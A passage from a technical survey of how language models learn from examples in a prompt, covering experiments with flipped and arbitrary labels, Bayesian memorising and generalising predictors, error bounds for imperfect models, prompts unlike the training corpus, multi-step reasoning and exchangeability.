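The disagreement between Min and Yoo comes more from method. Min and colleagues emphasised averages over many datasets, which hide large differences between tasks. On tasks where a model barely beats guessing even with correct labels, wrong labels can't lower accuracy much. Many of Min's results also came from the "channel" method, which compares the probability of the review given each label instead of the probability of each label given the review. Yoo and colleagues found that this method makes models less sensitive to wrong labels.

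Model size and the number of demonstrations also matter. Pan and colleagues tested three families of models on 16 datasets, using correct labels, random labels, and arbitrary labels such as numbers. As models grew or received more demonstrations, accuracy stayed roughly flat with random labels but rose with arbitrary ones. With the largest models and 32 demonstrations, it was well above the random-label level. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 model did as well with arbitrary labels as with correct ones. They concede that a model may handle arbitrary labels by connecting them to concepts from pre-training, which would make task learning an advanced form of task recognition.

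### Labels in newer models

Later experiments confirm that label correctness matters, even in small models. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) tested models with about a billion weights, including Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. On 16 datasets that require understanding a passage, accuracy varied strongly with the share of correct labels. When at most a quarter of the labels were correct, adding demonstrations lowered accuracy.

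All the models also scored higher on the flipped mapping when given consistently flipped demonstrations. This is weaker evidence of learning than it looks, because a model that starts out following the usual meanings scores below chance on the flipped mapping and can improve just by its predictions moving toward chance.

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, argues that models with 1 to 12 billion weights cannot flip their labels. But the paper's main measure counts predictions that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is zero for any model because the two labels always differ. The accuracies are more informative. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B classified 92.5% of film reviews correctly after eight correct demonstrations and 47.4% after eight flipped ones, so it followed the flipped mapping about half the time. One flipped demonstration lowered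 accuracy by only 5 to 10 points on such tasks, so the model was still changing its answers as flipped demonstrations accumulated. The prompt also included an instruction to classify the sentiment, which favours the labels' usual meanings.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, measured the competition between word meanings and demonstrations in four sizes of Qwen3 base model. Each prompt had 12 demonstrations of a simple distinction, such as animals versus food. They scored each prompt by its margin, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the correct label's probability and the other label's. When the words are flipped, the correct label is the one that fits the demonstrations. A margin of 1.05 means the correct label is almost three times as probable as the other.

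| Weights | Arbitrary labels | Ordinary words | Flipped words | Part following the demonstrations | Part following word meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | 0.32 | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7B | 0.87 | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4B | 1.62 | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8B | 2.43 | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

The last two columns are half the sum and half the difference of the margins for ordinary and flipped words. Both parts grow with model size, but the part that follows the demonstrations grows faster. Wei's finding about scale therefore reappears within one model family, at much smaller sizes than in 2023. In the instruction-tuned 4B model, both parts were about 2.5 times as large as in the base model, so their ratio was nearly the same.

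At every size, flipped words gave a smaller margin than arbitrary labels. Chiang and Yogatama's theory predicts this, since using "animal" to mean food is less usual than using "foo" to mean food.

Gao and Gao also traced how a 4B model uses arbitrary labels. As the model reads a demonstration, it stores the sentence's class at the position of the label that follows. At the query, it looks for stored classes that match the new sentence's class and copies their labels. When they replaced one demonstration's sentence with another of the same class, the margin moved by only 0.08, compared with 2.87 for a sentence of the opposite class. The prompt supplies the pairing of "foo" with food, while the ability to recognise food and the lookup procedure come from pre-training.

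Random labels still show which answers are possible, and models use that information heavily. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six base models (0.8 to 8 billion weights) a prompt with eight animal descriptions, all labelled "cat". On new descriptions of dogs, accuracy was at most 12%, compared with 51–86% when the labels in the prompt were balanced. When the labels were five different nonsense words, the models put 42–67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog".

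Varied nonsense labels give no information about the difference between cats and dogs, but eight labels without a single "dog" are good evidence that the next label will not be "dog" either. Liu treats such labels as uninformative, and therefore considers the result with varied nonsense words inconsistent with Bayesian accounts. Yet Liu accepts the equivalent point about identical labels, which are strong evidence for a task with a constant answer.

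Replacing label words is a narrow test of learning. *CL-bench* (2026) contains 1,899 realistic tasks that require a model to learn new knowledge from a supplied context and apply it. In February 2026 the best model tested, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of them. Stronger models have come out since, and a model that can learn from context can still fail a task, for example by overlooking a requirement.

### Training on functions instead of text

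With real text, nobody can list what a model met in pre-training. Garg and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, avoided this problem by training transformers on functions of their own choosing. For each training sequence, they drew a function $f$ from a class $\mathcal{F}$, such as linear functions, and drew random inputs. The network $T_\omega$ saw the earlier inputs with their values and had to predict the value at the next input. Mao and colleagues write the training objective as

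$$\mathbb{E}_{x_1, \dots, x_n,\, f} \left[ \sum_{i=2}^{n} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i),\; T_\omega([x_1, f(x_1), \dots, x_i])\big) \right]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss such as the squared error. The networks learned to predict new functions from their examples, including sparse linear functions, small neural networks and decision trees, as long as the function came from the class in their training.

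This training setup differs from ordinary pre-training in ways that limit what the results imply. The loss covers only the values $f(x_i)$, while a language model must predict everything, including the next input. Every training sequence is a list of demonstrations, so the network is trained directly to learn from examples, an ability that a language model picks up as a by-product. The inputs are vectors of real numbers instead of tokens. Most networks in this line of work have fewer than six layers, although Garg's was close in size to GPT-2. The experiments show what transformers can learn from examples, but they don't show whether training on text gives them this ability.

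### Memorising and generalising predictors

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós and colleagues (2023) drew a fixed set of linear functions, trained a network only on sequences generated from that set, and varied the number of functions in it. Such a network could follow either of two strategies, which *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) calls the memorising and the generalising predictor.

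The memorising predictor assumes that the current function is one of the $D$ functions in the training set. It weights each by how well it fits the examples so far. With coefficients $w_1, \dots, w_D$ and noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the values, its estimate is

$$\hat{w}_M = \frac{\sum_j w_j \, e^{-E_j / 2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-E_j / 2\sigma^2}}, \qquad E_j = \sum_i (y_i - w_j \cdot x_i)^2$$

The generalising predictor assumes that the coefficients come from the distribution that produced the training set, here a standard normal distribution. Its estimate is ridge regression, a least-squares fit that shrinks the coefficients slightly towards zero:

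$$\hat{w}_G = \left( X^\top X + \sigma^2 I \right)^{-1} X^\top y$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs and $y$ holds their values.

Take lines through the origin, and suppose that training used only the slopes −2, 0.5 and 2, with a noise variance of 0.25. The prompt comes from an unseen line with slope 1.2, and its examples alternate between the points (1, 1.2) and (2, 2.4). The two predictors then estimate the slope as follows:

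| Examples | Memorising | Generalising |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 1.17 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.19 |

After two examples, the memorising predictor averages the slopes 0.5 and 2. With more examples, it settles on 0.5, the best fit among the lines it memorised, and its estimate gets worse. The generalising predictor's estimate approaches the true slope.

Raventós and colleagues found that networks trained on few functions behaved like the memorising predictor. With enough training functions, they behaved like ridge regression and did well on functions absent from training. Mao and colleagues interpret the first behaviour as skill recognition and the second as skill learning.

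The second behaviour is puzzling because the memorising predictor has the lowest expected loss on the training distribution, however many functions that distribution contains. A network that generalises has therefore not fit the distribution exactly. It can handle new functions because it has come closer to the process from which the researchers drew the training functions. An exact fit, which Xie and colleagues' theorem assumes, would have prevented skill learning here.

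Wurgaft and colleagues offer an explanation of why networks generalise. They studied a regression task, a classification task, and sequences of balls drawn from urns whose contents stay the same. In the urn task, the memorising predictor averages over the urns used in training, while the generalising predictor counts the balls of each colour and adds one to each count, as in the formula $(r+1)/(r+b+2)$ for the coin of unknown bias. In all three tasks, they compared the networks' predictions with those of both predictors at many stages of training.

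With the amount of training held fixed, networks changed from memorising to generalising as the number of tasks grew. With an intermediate number of tasks, networks that first learned to generalise switched to memorising when trained for longer. A network's skill learning can therefore disappear while its loss on the training tasks falls.

The researchers model a network's prediction as a weighted average,

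$$h = \eta \, M + (1 - \eta) \, G$$

where $M$ and $G$ are the two predictors and $\eta$ is the posterior probability of the memorising one. The weight depends on two things. The memorising predictor fits the training data better, and this advantage counts for more as training continues. But it is also more complex, since it must store every task, and the model assumes that training favours simple solutions. More tasks raise the cost of memorising, so the return to memorising comes later, and the delay grows faster than the number of tasks. With three fitted parameters, this model predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly, including in conditions that the researchers had not used for fitting.

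In these experiments, $\eta$ measures where a network lies on a scale between recognition and learning. Language models may do something similar, memorising common tasks and handling rare ones with general procedures.

A model that generalises to new functions from a known class may not generalise to new classes. Yadlowsky and colleagues trained transformers on mixtures of several function families in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023). When the families were well represented in training, the transformers were close to optimal at identifying the right family and fitting a function within it. Their predictions got worse on functions outside those families, even in simple extrapolation tasks.

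### A new line from a known class

The line with slope 1.2 is a new function from a known class, and the generalising predictor infers it correctly. Both predictors use Bayes' rule with a prior from training, but the memorising predictor's prior covers only three slopes, while the generalising predictor's covers all slopes. The generalising predictor has already learned straight lines as a class, and the slope is an unobserved variable within that class.

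Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, make this precise for linear functions that come in groups. The functions in each group vary around a typical one. If this variation is normally distributed, the posterior can be calculated exactly. Examples change the posterior by re-weighting the groups and by shifting the estimate within each group towards the function that fits the examples.

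Suppose that one group of lines has slopes around 1 and an equally common group has slopes around −1, with a variance of 0.1 in each. Every example is the point (1, 0.4), and the noise variance is 0.25:

| Examples | Probability of the group around 1 | Estimated slope within that group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.999 | 0.48 |
| 64 | 0.9995 | 0.42 |

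A few examples are enough to identify the group, but the estimate is then still closer to the group's typical line than to the data. It approaches 0.4 only after more examples. The same posterior would look like recognition in a test with one example and like learning in a test with 64.

Lin and Lee's analysis predicts that a few examples with random labels can help if they carry enough information to select the right group, but that with many examples the model should begin to fit the wrong labels and its accuracy should fall. Lin and Lee observed this pattern in Mistral 7B, Mixtral, Llama 2 and GPT-4, and suggest that earlier studies missed it because those studies used too few examples. The analysis also offers an explanation for why accuracy sometimes gets worse before it improves, since a few examples may first select the wrong group.

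One can repeat the step from functions to classes. Let $C$ stand for a class, such as lines or decision trees, and $w$ for a particular function within it. The posterior predictive is then

$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_C p(C \mid \text{prompt}) \int p(y \mid w, C, \text{prompt}) \; p(w \mid C, \text{prompt}) \, dw$$

Choosing $C$ is recognition, even if the model has never met the particular $w$. If the class is also new, we can add a prior over kinds of classes, and repeat this step as needed. With a prior broad enough to cover every computable function, all learning would count as recognition. The "foo" and "bar" example also counts, because it is a new pairing within the familiar practice of naming things. Whether a function is new therefore depends on the level at which we describe the generators.

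Part of the distinction remains whichever level is chosen. A Bayesian predictor can never infer a function that lies outside the support of its prior at every level, however many examples it receives. In Yadlowsky's experiments, the training families set a limit of this kind in practice. The equivalent limit for a language model is unknown, partly because the model may be able to perform new tasks by combining steps it has already learned.

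The speed of improvement also differs. When the right function is on a finite list, the weight on the other functions falls exponentially, as in Xie and colleagues' theory, and the total extra log loss has a fixed upper limit. When the model must estimate a continuous quantity such as a slope, the squared error falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples, and the total extra loss grows by about half a bit each time $n$ doubles. Researchers can look for this difference in a model's learning curve without first deciding whether the function was new.

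### Gradient descent in the forward pass

A rival account holds that a transformer learns from demonstrations by imitating gradient descent as it processes the prompt. Take a linear model with coefficients $w_0$ and one gradient step of size $\eta$ on its squared error over the demonstrations. Its prediction for a new input $x$ becomes

$$w_1 \cdot x = w_0 \cdot x + \eta \sum_i (y_i - w_0 \cdot x_i)\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

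The sum adds the errors on the demonstrations, each weighted by how similar its input is to $x$, and a simplified "linear" attention layer can compute exactly such a sum. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, rederive this equivalence for suitably chosen weights. They also show that any context affects a transformer block in the same way as a small change to its weights, though they note that a series of such changes can always be written algebraically as gradient steps. Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that the evidence comes from hand-constructed weights or from networks trained specifically to learn in context, neither of which resembles a real language model. They found that in LLaMA-7B, which had ordinary pre-training, in-context learning and gradient descent respond differently to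 the order of the demonstrations and change the output probabilities in different ways. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compared in-context learning with actual gradient training on artificial grammars in 18 open models. The two methods gave similar probabilities to strings while the models had only partly learned a grammar, but the probabilities diverged as the models became more proficient. This counts against the idea that in-context learning reproduces ordinary fine-tuning, but it does not rule out some other iterative procedure. Such a procedure would not contradict the data generation view, since gradient descent is one way to compute the ridge regression estimate that Bayes' rule gives.

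## Imperfect fit and prompts unlike the corpus

Xie and colleagues' theorem applies to a model that fits the corpus exactly, which no trained network does. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2026) splits an imperfect model's error into two parts. The Bayes gap is the squared difference between the model's prediction and the best possible prediction. The posterior variance is the error that remains even with the best possible prediction, because a few examples rarely determine the function that produced them.

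### The Bayes gap and the posterior variance

Let $f$ be the unknown function, $D$ the examples in the prompt, $x$ the query and $M$ the model's prediction. For squared error, the best prediction is the posterior mean $\bar{f}(x)$, and

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - M)^2 \mid D\big] = \big(M - \bar{f}(x)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big(f(x) \mid D\big)$$

We can prove this by writing $f(x) - M$ as $(f(x) - \bar{f}(x)) + (\bar{f}(x) - M)$ and expanding the square. The cross term averages to zero because $\bar{f}(x)$ is the mean of $f(x)$ given the examples.

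Suppose the coin with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8 has come up heads twice. The posterior mean of the bias is then 0.765 and the posterior variance is 0.020. A model that predicts 0.70 has a Bayes gap of 0.004, so its expected squared error is 0.024. Better training could remove only the 0.004, because reducing the remaining 0.020 requires more tosses.

The identity holds for any model, but a bound on the Bayes gap needs assumptions about the network and its training. Wakayama and Suzuki consider $N$ training prompts with $p$ numerical examples each, drawn from a mixture of task types such as linear functions and curves. Their simplified transformer turns each example into $m$ numbers, averages these over all the examples, and predicts from the average and the query. Apart from constants and logarithms, the expected Bayes gap is at most

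$$m^{-2\alpha/d} + \frac{m}{pN} + \frac{1}{N}$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates in one example and $\alpha$, which is at most 1, measures how smoothly the best prediction depends on the examples. A larger $m$ allows a closer approximation but leaves more to estimate from the data. With the best choice of $m$, the first two terms together shrink like $(pN)^{-2\alpha/(d+2\alpha)}$. If $\alpha = 1$ and each example has one input and one output, halving this quantity takes four times as much data. With nine inputs it takes 64 times as much. The last term depends only on the number of prompts, so longer prompts cannot fully replace a greater variety of tasks.

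More pre-training does not reduce the posterior variance, which falls only as the prompt gets longer. Wakayama and Suzuki bound this variance by the error of the best method for the true task type, plus a penalty for not knowing the type. The penalty falls exponentially with the number of examples if each example provides, on average, some evidence against every wrong type.

The researchers checked this with a GPT-2 network trained on a mixture of linear and non-linear functions. The Bayes gap generally fell as they increased the number of training prompts or the number of examples in each. After a few examples, the network's error was close to that of a Bayesian predictor that knew the type of function from the start.

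The bound assumes that functions and inputs stay within fixed limits, that examples are independent given the function, and that test prompts come from the same distribution as training prompts. It also assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest training loss. Wakayama and Suzuki suggest that language models train on so much data that essentially only the posterior variance remains. The path-finding experiments give reason to doubt this, because training in them stopped far from the lowest loss.

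If test prompts come from a different distribution than the training prompts, the Bayes gap can grow by at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar penalty for a change in the distribution of tasks. Such bounds are useful for prompts that differ slightly from the training data, but they allow too much error to be informative about very different ones.

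### Prompts with probability zero

The loss does not determine how a model continues a prompt outside the support of the corpus distribution. That distribution does not define a correct continuation either, because calculating the conditional probability of a continuation would mean dividing by the prompt's probability, which is zero.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that much of what people value in language models is how they behave on prompts unlike the corpus, so low loss cannot explain it. They call a property non-identifiable if models with the same loss can differ in it. Their simplest example is a language whose only strings are ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. These strings obey two rules: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and no a follows a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule. A model could still obey the first by adding two b's, but nothing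 in the training data requires it to.

The researchers trained small transformers on this language and tested them on impossible prompts of eight letters. They also trained two sets of networks with an additional loss on completions of impossible prompts. The extra examples had unequal numbers of a's and b's for one set and equal numbers for the other.

| Training | Loss on normal strings | Completions with equal numbers |
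| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal strings only | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| Plus unequal completions | 0.0223 | 0% |
| Plus equal completions | 0.0199 | 83.0% |

The losses are nearly the same, but the behaviour on impossible prompts is very different. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well. For instance, a network could fit the normal strings by tracking how many more a's than b's it has read, and the same calculation would give the right number of b's after "abaa". A network that counted only the a's at the start would fit the normal strings equally well but get "abaa" wrong.

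Their comparison with chance is less informative. They put chance at zero because untrained networks never balanced the letters, but untrained networks have not learned to produce any sensible strings.

### Prompts that are merely rare

Hardly any real prompt has probability exactly zero, but a model can be wrong about very rare prompts with almost no increase in loss. Reizinger and colleagues prove this for the mixture of hidden Markov models that Xie and colleagues used. They start from a distribution that can learn from examples and change only its predictions after complete prompts, shifting just enough probability from the best label to the second-best to reverse their order. The KL divergence between the original and changed distributions is at most about one bit times the probability that a document has the layout of such a prompt.

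If one document in a million has that layout, the altered model's average loss rises by at most about a millionth of a bit per document, yet it gives the wrong label every time. Longer prompts are rarer still, so the loss added by errors on them shrinks towards zero. A model can therefore be arbitrarily close to the corpus distribution in KL divergence and still fail to learn from examples.

The proof shows that such a model exists but doesn't show that training would produce it. A network uses the same weights for prompts as for ordinary text, which contains many parallel structures. To fail only on prompts, the network would have to treat them as a special case, and nothing in training encourages that. Reizinger and colleagues agree that real language models learn from examples, but they argue that the explanation has to include the architecture and the training method as well as the loss.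 The LSTM's advantage over transformers in the GINC experiments supports this view.

### Equal loss, different results after further training

Networks with different weights can produce the same probabilities. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) studied such differences using artificial text whose true probabilities the researchers could calculate. Most of their models were masked language models, which predict a hidden token from the text on both sides of it. After pre-training, the researchers trained a linear classifier on each model's internal representations to recover the text's hidden grammatical categories.

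They compared a normally trained transformer with one that had an extra training objective designed to make its representations less useful. A third "model" was a lookup table that used the exact probabilities as its representations. These are the results on two classification tasks:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
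| Harmful extra objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the lowest possible loss and the worst accuracy. A trained network's representations therefore contain usable information beyond the probabilities it outputs. Accuracy also rose when training continued after the loss had stopped falling, and larger models were more accurate than smaller ones with nearly the same loss.

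Liu and colleagues explain these differences by flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly. Even at the lowest loss, a model can't predict text perfectly, so each batch of training data still moves the weights in a slightly different direction. They prove that under certain conditions these random movements lead to flatter solutions. On one artificial dataset, their measure of sharpness, the opposite of flatness, fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as models grew, while accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. This is a correlation, and they prove a direct link between flatness and useful representations only for a very simple language of matching brackets.

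Two models that fit the corpus exactly still give the same probabilities after any prompt in the support. Liu and colleagues measured differences that appear when someone trains on top of the model, so these differences matter more for post-training than for in-context learning.

There is less evidence from real text, where models do not reach the lowest possible loss and researchers cannot calculate how far they are from it. Liu and colleagues cite Tay and colleagues' finding that a deep, narrow transformer did better on later tasks than a wide, shallow one with the same pre-training loss. The additional loss that Teoh and colleagues tested raised benchmark accuracy slightly without improving next-token prediction. These differences are compatible with the strong overall correlation between pre-training loss and later performance, which Liu and colleagues also acknowledge.

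### Strange instructions for familiar tasks

A prompt can be unlike the corpus because its wording is unfamiliar or because its task is. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) treats these cases separately. In Indian English, for example, "please revert with the numbers" means "please reply with the numbers". If a corpus used "revert" only for undoing changes, the instruction would be unfamiliar even though writing a reply would be a familiar task.

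Exact Bayesian inference works badly in this case. The posterior probability of each task includes the factor $p(\text{instruction} \mid \text{task})$. If that factor is zero for the task of writing a reply, the task's posterior probability is zero, and no number of demonstrations can raise it. If no known task gives nonzero probability to both the instruction and the demonstrations, the whole prompt has probability zero and the posterior is undefined.

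Tong and colleagues assume that a strange instruction counts against the right task by only a finite amount. They represent instructions as vectors of numbers and take the logarithm of the ratio between an instruction's probability under a rival task and its probability under the right one. They then extrapolate this value along a line from a familiar instruction to the strange one. Suppose this gives a penalty of 10 bits and each demonstration provides 2 bits of evidence for the right task. Five demonstrations cancel the penalty, and after ten the evidence favours the right task by 10 bits, or about 1,000 to one.

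If every demonstration has a different strange instruction, the penalties add up. With a penalty of 1 bit each, the demonstrations still win, but at half the speed. With 3 bits each, every additional demonstration makes the prediction worse. Tong and colleagues distinguish seven prompt formats on this basis:

| Instruction in the prompt | Example | Do more demonstrations identify the task? |
| --- | --- | --- |
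| Familiar, given once | "Classify ticket priority" | Yes |
| Familiar, repeated | "task: sentiment" in every record | Yes |
| Familiar, varying | "sentiment" in one record, "tone" in another | Yes, and the wording adds evidence |
| Strange, given once | "revert" for "reply" | Yes, if the penalty is finite |
| Strange, repeated | "operation: Atlas" in every record | Yes, if the penalty is finite |
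| Strange, varying | A different private label in each record | Only if evidence grows faster than the penalties |
| Mostly familiar | Occasional typos such as "sentimnet" | Only if evidence grows faster than the penalties |

It is reasonable to assume that the penalty is finite, because a language model gives nearly every text some probability above zero. But the corpus does not determine its size. The theorem for strange instructions also includes a term for the difference between the real model and the assumed extension, and more demonstrations do not necessarily reduce that term. Repeating an instruction adds no further penalty only because the theory assumes that the writer chose it once and copied it. A real model might count each copy as new evidence for the wrong task.

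In one experiment, researchers gave Qwen3-235B-A22B between 1 and 50 demonstrations of addition. Some prompts used the plus sign, some always used a multiplication sign, and some varied between multiplication, division and subtraction signs. The answers were always sums. The researchers measured how much each added demonstration changed the log probability of the correct digits. The log probability hardly changed with the plus sign. With the multiplication sign, it changed a lot at first but became steadier. With varying signs, it kept jumping even after many demonstrations.

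This agrees with the theory, but the test used a single query, and steady probabilities can still be wrong. Tong and colleagues recognise that the multiplication sign is not strictly a strange instruction, since nobody can show that the corpus never used it with sums.

The amount of evidence in each demonstration matters too. "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" fit both "name the capital" and "name the largest city", so they leave open whether the answer for the United States is Washington, D.C. or New York. "Australia → Sydney" and "Turkey → Istanbul" rule out "name the capital". In a similar test with countries and sports, Qwen3-235B-A22B was 20.2% accurate with eight ambiguous demonstrations and 60.2% accurate with eight that pointed to one rule.

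### Rare tasks and heavy-tailed training data

A task that is rare in the corpus but not absent has a low prior probability, which demonstrations can overcome. How many it takes depends on the tails of the prior, that is, on how quickly probability falls for tasks far from the typical ones. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, compare normal distributions, whose tails fall very fast, with heavy-tailed ones. For an exact Bayesian predictor with $T$ examples of a task $\theta^*$, they bound a measure of the error in identifying the task by

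$$\frac{c}{T} \log \frac{1}{\pi(\theta^*)} + O\!\left(\frac{\log T}{T}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the density of the prior and $c$ is a constant. Only the first term depends substantially on the prior. This table gives $\log_2 (1/\pi)$ for a normal distribution and a heavy-tailed one (a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom), both with a standard deviation of 1:

| Standard deviations from the typical task | Normal | Heavy-tailed |
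| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 7.3 |
| 6 | 27.3 | 11.1 |

The normal prior needs about two and a half times as many examples to make the first term equally small when the task is six standard deviations away, but it is slightly better when the task is one standard deviation away.

Heavy tails also increase the number of training tasks a network needs before it performs well on new ones, because a limited set of tasks poorly represents a distribution in which extreme tasks matter. Azizian and Hasan trained transformers on linear regression. With an unlimited supply of training tasks, heavy-tailed training data gave lower error on very unusual tasks and slightly higher error on typical ones. With few training tasks, the advantage on unusual tasks disappeared.

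Sequences with long memory, where later values depend strongly on much earlier ones, also required more training tasks. Reducing the number of tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error on these sequences but barely changed it when the dependence was weaker. Azizian and Hasan suggest that a long-tailed mixture of tasks may similarly help language models learn from prompts, but they tested only numerical sequences.

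### Building a new task from familiar steps

If a task has a prior probability of exactly zero, neither demonstrations nor clearer instructions can make a Bayesian predictor select it. A model may still be able to carry it out as a series of tasks it knows.

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why Think Step by Step?*, trace this possibility to the local structure of training data. Documents usually mention things that are closely connected, and different documents overlap. Suppose that some texts report rainfall together with the level of a river, and others report the river's level together with whether a bridge is closed. No text mentions both the rain and the bridge. The river is high on 70% of rainy days, and the bridge closes on 90% of days when the river is high and 10% of days when it is low. If rain affects the bridge only through the river, the probability that the bridge is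 closed on a rainy day is

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$$

As with the question about a company founder's birthplace, the training loss does not directly constrain the answer. A model that has not connected the rain with the bridge might give the overall closure rate, which is only 26% if the river is high on 20% of all days. But if the model first writes a river level and then predicts whether the bridge is closed, it uses only relationships that appeared in its training data. Over many attempts, it reports a closed bridge 66% of the time.

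Prystawski and colleagues proved that intermediate steps reduce error in this way for variables in a simple chain. They also trained a language model on samples from larger networks of variables, where each sample included only some of the variables. Intermediate steps helped only when the training samples contained variables that strongly influence one another. The steps let the model use facts it learned separately, though they add no new information about the world.

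*Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (Jiao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to prompts with worked solutions. Each step of a solution belongs to a task from pre-training, such as multiplication or subtraction, but the sequence of tasks may be new. With $m$ demonstrations of direct answers, uncertainty about the task shrinks roughly like $r^m$, where a smaller $r$ means clearer demonstrations. With worked solutions, it shrinks roughly like $r^{mK}$, where $K$ is the smallest number of steps in which a wrong sequence differs from the right one. For $r = 0.5$, $m = 4$ and $K = 3$, $r^m$ is about 0.06 and $r^{mK}$ is about 0.0002.

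The comparison shows why worked solutions can be more informative than answers alone, but the full bounds guarantee almost nothing in practice. Jiao and colleagues do not assume an exact fit, and their term for pre-training error grows with the vocabulary size raised to the power of the context length plus two. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of ten, ignoring constants, this term falls below 1 only after about $10^{240}$ training tokens. Another term divides the mismatch between old and new sequences of tasks by the probability of the entire prompt. Long prompts have very low probability, so this term would normally be far above 1 too.

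Tong and colleagues give a simpler bound on how errors accumulate over $K$ steps. The final answer is right if every step is right, so the probability of a wrong answer is at most the sum of the error probabilities of the steps:

$$\text{error} \le \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \left( \beta_k e^{-\alpha_k N} + \varepsilon_k \right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of demonstrations, $\alpha_k$ is the rate at which they identify step $k$, $\beta_k$ is the initial difficulty of identifying it, and $\varepsilon_k$ is the model's own error on that step. More demonstrations reduce only the error that comes from misidentifying a step.

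If a plan has 20 steps, each with a 1% probability of error, the probability of at least one error is at most 20%. It is about 18% if the errors are independent. Raising the error probability of one step to 30% raises the bound to 49%, so a single unfamiliar step can make a plan much less reliable. Splitting a task into smaller steps lowers the bound only if the error probability per step falls by a larger factor than the number of steps rises. For example, replacing five steps at 4% each with 20 steps at 1% each leaves the bound at 20%.

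Tong and colleagues tested two plans for seven-digit addition on Llama 3.2 3B. The first used six-digit addition, one-digit addition, multiplication by ten and a final step to combine the results. The model had received additional training on each of these operations. The second included seven-digit additions among its intermediate steps, with no training for them, and it produced worse results than asking the model for the answer directly. This illustrates how an unfamiliar step can hurt performance, but it is a very easy test of the theory because the second plan required the same operation it was supposed to replace. The researchers also supplied both plans, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model can find a good plan for itself.

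## Consistency of predictions and the effect of a model's own output

When a model carries out a plan, each step it writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next step. The data generation view assumes that these predictions still follow the rules of probability. Researchers have mostly tested this assumption on data whose order should not matter, such as coin flips, because the rules then have exact consequences that are easy to check.

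### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

A sequence of observations is exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint probability unchanged. The colours drawn from the urn are exchangeable, even though each draw changes the urn's contents. Red, red, black, red has probability 1/20, and so does every other order of three reds and one black. Ordinary text is not exchangeable, since shuffling its words usually produces nonsense.

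Independent draws from a source with unknown properties are always exchangeable. If a coin lands heads with probability $\theta$, three heads and one tail have probability $\theta^3(1-\theta)$ in any order, and averaging over possible values of $\theta$ preserves this. De Finetti's theorem, which *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) reviews, is the converse. If an infinite sequence is exchangeable, its probabilities have the form

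$$p(z_1, \dots, z_n) = \int \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(z_i \mid \theta) \; \pi(\theta) \, d\theta$$

A forecaster whose predictions ignore the order of the observations predicts as if a hidden quantity $\theta$ stayed fixed throughout and each observation were drawn independently given $\theta$. The prior $\pi$ exists even if the forecaster never calculated it. For the urn, $\theta$ is the bias of a coin and $\pi$ is uniform.

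The theorem would let us call a model Bayesian without looking for a latent concept inside the network. Ye, Yang and colleagues use it in *Pre-training and In-context Learning IS Bayesian Inference a la De Finetti* to interpret pre-training as a Bayesian method that fits the posterior predictive directly, without a separate prior. But the theorem applies only if the model's predictions are exchangeable, and next-token training does not enforce this. Order matters in most of the corpus, so a predictor could follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still respond to the order of examples, as an exact predictor would in the GINC experiments. If a model's predictions are not exchangeable, then it does not treat examples as independent draws from one fixed source, but other Bayesian accounts of the model could still be correct.

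### Why imagined data should not change the average forecast

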